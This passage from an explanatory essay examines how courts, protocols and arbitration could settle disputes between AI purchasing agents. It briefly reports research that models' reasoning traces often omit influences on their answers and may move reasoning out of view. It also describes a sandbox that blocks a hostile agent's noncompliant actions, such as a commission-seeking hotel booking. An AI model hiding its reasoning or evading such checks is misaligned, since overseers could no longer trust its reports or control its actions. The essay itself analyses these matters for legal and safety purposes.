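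The seller should lose protection only for what a check would have revealed. AP2 deliberately lets the agent disclose only the entries relevant to the order, so a limit that the agent kept hidden should not count against the seller. This makes the rule almost useless for variant (b). If the packaging firm had checked the mandate, it would have found approved boxes, an approved quantity and nothing about indemnities. Unless the mandate had listed the terms that the agent could accept, a court would still have to ask whether indemnities are usual in the packaging trade.

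## Proving what was agreed and settling disputes

Once a court has decided what an agent had power to accept, it must still determine what the agent did accept. Suppose the standard terms on the packaging firm's website promise delivery within ten business days. In their messages, the agents agree on "within five days". The order that the buyer's agent pays for lists only the boxes, the quantity and the price. When the boxes arrive late, the mail-order company produces a log in which the seller's agent confirmed the five days. The packaging firm's log ends before that message, and the firm has since rewritten its terms page.

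When people negotiate a contract, they usually leave drafts and e-mails, and someone can testify about the conversation. When AI agents negotiate, each company has only the records its software kept. A provider may hold some of these, since the Future of Privacy Forum lists action logs among the ways providers manage the risk of errors. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) ask which record governs when two agents' records disagree, and conclude that the parties have no reliable way to record negotiated terms so that both are bound. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, McCormack adds that AI has made forged documents easy to produce, and that almost every dispute depends on some document.

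A judge could still reach a decision. Courts generally prefer a negotiated term to a conflicting one in a standard form, and the payment records might show which log is complete. But the firm's standard terms may provide that they are the entire agreement, and an expert would charge far more than $400 to examine both logs.

### The Legal Context Protocol

In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and Fisher's company, Integra Ledger, which uses blockchains to protect legal documents, launched an open standard for this problem. Google, IBM and the stablecoin company Circle are among the founding contributors to the Legal Context Protocol. The Legal Context Protocol's *x402 Integration* sets out how it works with x402, a payment protocol for software that Cloudflare and Coinbase founded. In the box sale, the steps would be:

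1. The packaging firm saves its terms as a separate file and puts a link to it at a fixed address on its website, where any agent knows to look.
2. When the buyer's agent asks to buy, the firm's system replies with a request for payment that includes the hash, or digital fingerprint, of the terms.
3. The agent downloads the terms, computes the hash itself and compares the two.
4. If they match, the agent saves its copy and pays.
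5. The firm's system returns a receipt with the same hash.

Months later, either company can recompute the hash from its saved file and compare it with the one recorded with the payment, without having to trust the other's records. If the packaging firm had since added an indemnity to the file, the hashes would not match.

If the mail-order company loses its copy of the terms, it can still use the hash to check whether another copy is genuine, but it cannot recover the text from the hash. The seller does not have to keep the terms online, so *Agent Legal Context*, an earlier draft of the protocol, recommends that agents always save them.

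The fingerprint is also optional. The protocol's core text, *The Standard*, requires only the link to the terms, so a seller can support the protocol without creating any proof. With only the link, an agent cannot tell whether the terms changed between its first visit and its payment. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* concedes that this favours whichever side kept better records, typically the larger one.

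Even with a fingerprint, or hash, the protocol would not settle the dispute about the five days. The Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* explains that one terms document can govern millions of sales, so the document's hash does not identify a particular deal. The hash would prove that the packaging firm's published terms promised ten business days. To prove the five days, the agents would have to write the change into a new file and hash that file. The protocol allows for terms negotiated in the moment, but somebody still has to make sure the file includes everything the agents agreed to.

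A matching hash does not prove consent either, because an agent could copy it from the payment request without opening the terms. The protocol's third level closes this gap by having the buyer's key sign the hash together with the details of the deal and the time. That signature shows that the mail-order company's system approved this text, but agency law determines whether the agent had authority to approve it. In variant (b), the record would mostly help the packaging firm by proving that the indemnity was in the terms under which the buyer's agent paid.

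The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes the protocol as making an agreement provable, not enforceable. Courts already admit electronic records authenticated by a hash, so the evidence should be usable. But *Appendix E* acknowledges that no binding authority decides whether an agent that pays after finding the terms has accepted them for its deployer. Because the standard is free and automated, it suits even a $400 sale, though companies must pay to store a copy of the terms for as long as somebody might sue.

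### When both copies read "five days"

Even if the agents made no mistakes and both companies hold identical, fingerprinted copies of the words "delivery within five days", variant (c) is still unresolved, because the phrase could mean either Tuesday or the following Thursday.

*Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864) also involved words that fit two things equally well. The buyer had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on the *Peerless*, but two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller meant the December one. When the cotton came on the later ship, the buyer refused it, and the court gave judgment for the buyer.

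Courts apply several other rules before they find that there is no contract. Hoffman mentions the burden of proof and the rule that an unclear term counts against the party who wrote it. If the mail-order company sued for late delivery, it would have to prove that the phrase meant calendar days, and it would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. But if the seller's agent had written the phrase first, the drafting rule would favour Tuesday. The result would then depend on which model wrote the phrase, which is arbitrary, though the messages would show which one did. Finding no contract would be the worst result for the mail-order company, because it could return the boxes but could not claim for the orders it failed to ship.

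The box sale also differs from *Raffles*, where each trader had a particular ship in mind. Neither company had any meaning of "five days" in mind, so there are no conflicting intentions. A court should therefore find it easier to supply a reasonable meaning, as it would for the lecture with no date in Holmes's example. Hoffman worries about deals that give the court nothing to work from. He borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of interpretation to a novel that several people write in turn, each making the best of the chapters so far. When two agents trade once, overnight, on a loose instruction, the court has no such history to build on.

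### What the agent did, and why

The mail-order company's lawyer may not be able to rely on the agents' own working notes to establish what "five days" meant. Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of record that lawyers tend to treat as one. A provenance record shows what an agent did: its instructions, permissions, tool calls and commitments, with times and signatures. Signed mandates already supply much of this. A fidelity record would reliably explain why the agent did it, and Hoffman doubts that one exists for most current models.

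A reasoning trace can omit what influenced a model's answer. Hoffman cites 2025 research in which Anthropic planted hints that demonstrably changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. He adds that incentives can push a model's reasoning out of the visible trace, so traces will not necessarily become more faithful as models improve.

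Questioning the agent afterwards would be worse, because a model composes a new answer each time, and it may differ from the last. A human buyer can at least try to remember what "five days" meant to them, and a lawyer can test that memory. The courts in *Quoine v B2C2* could avoid this problem because the program was deterministic and the programmer could testify about its design.

Hoffman also discusses an older proposal by the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who imagined contracts in which the parties set a broad objective and a machine works out the specific terms when they are needed. No court would have to interpret the contract, because the machine would already have done so. That could work if both companies agreed to obey one machine, but the box sale involves two, each pursuing its own deployer's goal.

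The traces still have some value as evidence. If the buyer's agent wrote "stock runs out Wednesday, so delivery by Tuesday is essential", the note helps show that the company needed the earlier date, but the packaging firm never saw it. The same sentence in a message to the seller's agent would be far better evidence, because a reasonable seller who received it would have understood the deadline. Deployers who care about a term should have their agents state it to the other side.

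### A clause that keeps the traces out

Hoffman has drafted a contract clause that would take most of this material out of disputes. Its main provisions are:

- The order, with any schedules it refers to, is the complete agreement and replaces all earlier communications, including those between agents.
- Prompts, logs and reasoning traces are not terms of the contract.
- Neither side may base a claim on an account of why an agent accepted something, even if somebody generates the account later by asking the agent.
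- Neither side may demand the other's prompts or traces in order to interpret or change the terms.

Despite the last two rules, a party can use the material to prove fraud, to show that the order is genuine and complete, to settle a dispute about authority, or to support a defence that the law does not let people waive. If a court admits the traces anyway, the parties do not intend them to affect how it interprets the agreement.

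This would save a lot of money, since no one would have to pay experts to argue about a model's reasoning. The court could still consider the purchasing manager's instruction in variant (b), where the dispute is about authority. In variant (c), it would have only the two words and the packaging trade's customs, which are probably all it could have relied on anyway.

The clause is harsher in the case of the conflicting logs. The order does not mention delivery, so the promise to deliver in five days would be disregarded along with the other messages, and the packaging firm would win. A seller's agent could promise almost anything in conversation and leave it out of the order. Buyers who accept such a clause need software that compares the final order with the messages before they pay.

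The clause would also affect the sale at $0.04. If the buyer's agent had noted that the price was "probably a typo", that note would be an account of why the agent accepted. The packaging firm would have given up any claim based on it unless it could prove fraud, because mistake is not a listed exception. The firm could probably still use its own price file, because it would be trying to show an error, not reinterpret the price. The clause cannot help a court decide whether the agents made a contract at all, because it is itself one of the terms they accepted.

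### Predicting the missing term

Arbel and Hoffman suggest another use for language models: predicting what the parties would have written. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they took signed contracts and hid a negotiated clause in each. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a dispute that the hidden clause would decide, and picked one of four answers. One contract was for a concert with a $40,000 fee, and readers had to decide whether the booking agency kept its commission after an injury made the artist cancel. The hidden clause let the agency keep the commission unless its gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

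Across three such contracts, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six AI models were right 88% of the time on the same contracts, and 87% of the time on 119 commercial contracts from US securities filings, most of them from 2026.

Much of this accuracy reflected what contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only a contract's title, they still scored 68%, more than the lawyers who had read the whole document. Across the 119 contracts, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, but only 60% when it reversed the rule. They scored 98% on promissory notes and 61% on indemnities, the clause at issue in variant (b). All six models failed on the same five contracts and gave the same wrong answer on two of them. A judge who relied on a unanimous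 answer from several models could therefore still be wrong about an unusual deal.

The models could also miss details after getting the main point right. Under one contract, a drinks company told its supplier to expect an order for about 110,000 extra bottles and then refused to take them. In 84 runs, models correctly answered that the supplier could demand payment, but they never chose the right basis for the price. In 81 of those runs, they chose the price list at the front of the contract.

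For variant (c), a model's answer would mostly reflect what "five days" normally means in packaging sales. This would help when neither company wants to pay a trade expert, but it would hurt a buyer who had negotiated for something unusual, such as weekend delivery. The experiment also had a correct answer, because people had written the hidden clauses. In the box sale, nobody at either company chose a meaning, so a model can only predict what two typical companies would have agreed.

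Arbel and Hoffman would have courts admit a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side can challenge, rather than as an authoritative answer. They would also let companies name the model in advance through a "Choice of Model" clause. Without such a clause, each side could try different models and prompts until it got a favourable answer. A prediction costs very little, so it suits a $400 dispute, provided the companies do not spend thousands of dollars arguing about the prompt.

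### Making the agent prove each step

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) try to prevent breaches so that there is less to dispute afterwards. The parties write their contract in a formal language, as precise statements that must hold throughout the job. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can act only through approved tools. With each request, such as a booking or a payment, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The difficult work falls on the agent, because finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy.

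In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not happen. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee, so the family cannot withhold it once the work is done. It releases the fee only when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, and refunds the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

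Some terms need judgment, such as whether a hotel is good. For these, the parties choose a model and a prompt when they sign, and agree to treat the model's verdict as true. The first verdict stands, so an agent cannot keep asking the model until it gets a better rating.

Variant (c) could hardly arise under such a contract, because a formal deadline has to be a date and a time. The company that wrote the template would have to choose between calendar and business days, and both companies could see the choice before they signed. A formal contract can still contain the wrong date, and the Airlock would then enforce it. The Airlock also cannot observe the delivery of physical goods, so it would depend on the carrier's delivery record. If the driver scanned the boxes at the wrong warehouse, the proof of delivery would still be valid and the money would go to the seller.

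Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the agreed conditions hold even if the agent is hostile, provided that the Airlock's software and its descriptions of the tools are correct. They developed the method for one agent under one contract, which is a different problem from two agents negotiating terms. Writing a formal contract for a single $400 sale would not be worthwhile, so small deals would depend on reusable templates. If the formal contract did not match what the companies wanted, the company that lost money would still have to go to court to recover it under ordinary law.

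### Card disputes

Buyers who pay by card can already dispute a purchase cheaply by asking the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the merchant ultimately bears the cost unless it can produce enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. Such evidence is harder to produce when an agent paid. The law firm expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to apply their existing fraud controls, which would also block many legitimate agents.

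In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises agent providers and merchants to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and on what conditions. It warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. It is not yet settled whether the current card rules will apply to agents. In the MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, a former chief data officer at Visa describes "a lot of negotiating" over whether and how they should apply.

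A chargeback is practical for a sale as small as the box sale, but it only returns money to buyers. If the boxes never arrived, the mail-order company could recover its $400 without hiring a lawyer. The packaging firm could not use a chargeback to undo its mistaken price. A chargeback also does not decide the parties' legal rights, so a merchant that loses one can still sue for the price.

Consumer Finance Monitor notes that some automated payment systems, such as stablecoins, cannot reverse a payment. A buyer who uses one gives up the chargeback and needs another remedy. Fisher and McCormack also warn about payments from anonymous cryptocurrency wallets. A card payment can be traced to a bank that has checked its customer's identity, but an anonymous wallet may leave no identifiable person against whom to enforce a judgment.

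### Arbitration chosen by software

The Legal Context Protocol's fourth level lets a seller name an arbitration service and a jurisdiction in the file that points to its terms. The seller can also include a fingerprint of the arbitration clause, so that nobody can later dispute its wording. The protocol does not require a dispute clause, although McCormack recommends one. The seller usually publishes the terms and so usually picks the forum. The buyer's agent can accept that forum, negotiate or shop elsewhere.

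American courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses. *Appendix E* relies on *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a clause on a cruise ticket that limited where passengers could sue. Arbitration has an advantage in cross-border disputes because most countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce arbitration decisions made in other countries. Consumer law can override these clauses, particularly in the European Union.

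A company that wants to escape arbitration can argue that its agent never validly agreed to it. In *Granite Rock v. Teamsters* (2010), the Supreme Court confirmed that a court normally decides whether an arbitration agreement was ever formed. So the packaging firm, or a buyer who objects to the forum, might have to pay for a court case before the cheap arbitration could begin. Regular trading partners, or the members of a marketplace, can avoid this by having humans sign the arbitration agreement in advance.

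The price of arbitration is the other obstacle. The American Arbitration Association has introduced an AI arbitrator trained on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the tool summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary, assesses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it. Both sides must agree to use the tool. As of February 2026 it handled only low-value construction disputes that arbitrators could decide on documents alone, though the association planned to extend it to other industries and larger claims that year.

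Disputes between agents would suit this format, because there are usually no witnesses, only messages and records. The association projected that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. Trials of the format had shown a smaller time saving, 20% to 25%, and had cut costs by at least 35%. Arbitration would still cost too much for the box sale. If an ordinary arbitration cost $1,000, the AI-assisted one would cost up to $650, more than the buyer paid for the boxes.

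Akin Gump also sees some risk that foreign courts would refuse to enforce the award, because the New York Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators" and lets a court reject one that violates its country's public policy. The human signature reduces that risk, but it is the hardest step to make cheap because a person has to read the file.

### A draft standard for agents' disputes

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a dispute system for much smaller sums. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts this individual's draft on its website but has not endorsed it. The draft expires in March 2027 unless Stone renews it. The IETF (2025) also published an earlier draft on agents' disputes, which had an expiry date of April 2026.

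Stone observes that proof of what an agent did does not prove that it did what the customer wanted. The system therefore sorts disputes into two groups. Code decides those it can settle from the records, such as whether an agent exceeded a signed limit. Arbitrators decide the rest, such as whether the goods were good enough or an instruction was ambiguous. Agents may flag a problem, but only the companies can file a claim. The money stays in escrow until the dispute ends.

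| | Sales up to $1,000 | Larger sales |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file a claim | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Who decides | A panel of AI arbitrators | Human arbitrators |
| Target time for a decision | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| How long escrow holds the money | 7 days | 21 days |

A claim about late boxes on the $400 order would cost $40, which the winner gets back. That is a sensible fee, and far lower than for any other form of arbitration discussed here. However, the system classifies a sale by its price rather than the sum in dispute, so the mistaken sale would go to an AI panel as a $400 matter, although the packaging firm stands to lose $3,600. At the correct price, the same order would have gone to human arbitrators. The firm might also have nothing to file, because a mistaken price is not among the nine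 types of dispute that Stone assigns to code or arbitrators.

The deadlines favour companies that watch their agents at weekends. If the buyer's agent flags a fault on Friday evening, the flag lapses on Monday evening unless somebody at the company turns it into a claim. If nobody complains in time, the seller gets the money. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens when the arbitrators miss their own deadline. Under its table of rules, the buyer gets a refund, but its text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel.

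Stone limits the first version to sales between American businesses and leaves open whether courts would enforce the arbitration agreement. Stone's company, SwarmSync, would choose the arbitrators, at least at first. Courts have long enforced awards by private arbitrators that an industry picks itself, but a judge might hesitate over a panel made up entirely of AI models, for the reasons Akin Gump gives in discussing the New York Convention.

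### Money held in escrow

Escrow changes who has to go to court. Without it, the packaging firm may ship the boxes and have to sue for payment, or the mail-order company may pay first and have to sue for the boxes. When software holds the money and releases it on proof of delivery, the side favored by the escrow rules already has the money, and the other side must decide whether a lawsuit is worth it, which for $400 it almost never is. For small sales, the escrow rules therefore matter more than contract law, and a company should read them as carefully as the price.

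The cost falls mainly on sellers, who wait for their money. If the 12,000 weekend orders averaged $500 each, a seven-day hold would tie up $6 million belonging to hundreds of suppliers. Some would raise their prices to cover the delay. Escrow also covers losses only up to the amount it holds. In the sale at $0.04, the account contains $400 and the packaging firm has shipped boxes worth $4,000, so even after a full refund to the buyer, the firm would still need to get its boxes back.

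Several of these systems may apply to one sale, since the card network, the marketplace, the payment provider and the seller's terms can each have a rule for the same complaint. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* predicts that private terms of this kind may resolve the next important disputes before courts or regulators do. If the escrow software releases the money to the packaging firm and the card issuer then grants the buyer a chargeback, the two decisions conflict. A marketplace could prevent this by stating in its terms which decision counts, but it cannot take away a right that card rules or consumer law give the buyer.

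### Testing the evidence and the forums

Arbel and Hoffman's method could be used to test the forums themselves. Before their agents traded, managers at several hundred companies would write down what they meant by phrases such as "five days" or "good condition", and researchers would keep the answers sealed. The researchers would then give the same records to AI panels, human arbitrators and a simple program that applied a fixed rule, such as counting calendar days. If the program matched the managers' answers as often as the panels did, small sales would not need a panel. The sample should include many companies that wanted something unusual, because the models did worst on those cases.

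To test the recorded hashes, an auditor should take a random sample of sales, ask both sides for the terms a year later, and count how often each side can produce a file that matches the hash. The auditor should also compare that file with the agents' messages, because a file can match the hash and still leave out much of what the agents agreed.

Researchers should also check whether the forum favours the side that chose it, by comparing sellers' success rates on similar facts in forums that sellers picked and forums that a marketplace assigned. The most informative enforcement case would be one in which a company refuses to pay an award because only its agent had accepted the arbitration clause. If courts in several places enforced such awards without a long hearing on contract formation, companies could rely on arbitration clauses that only their agents had accepted.
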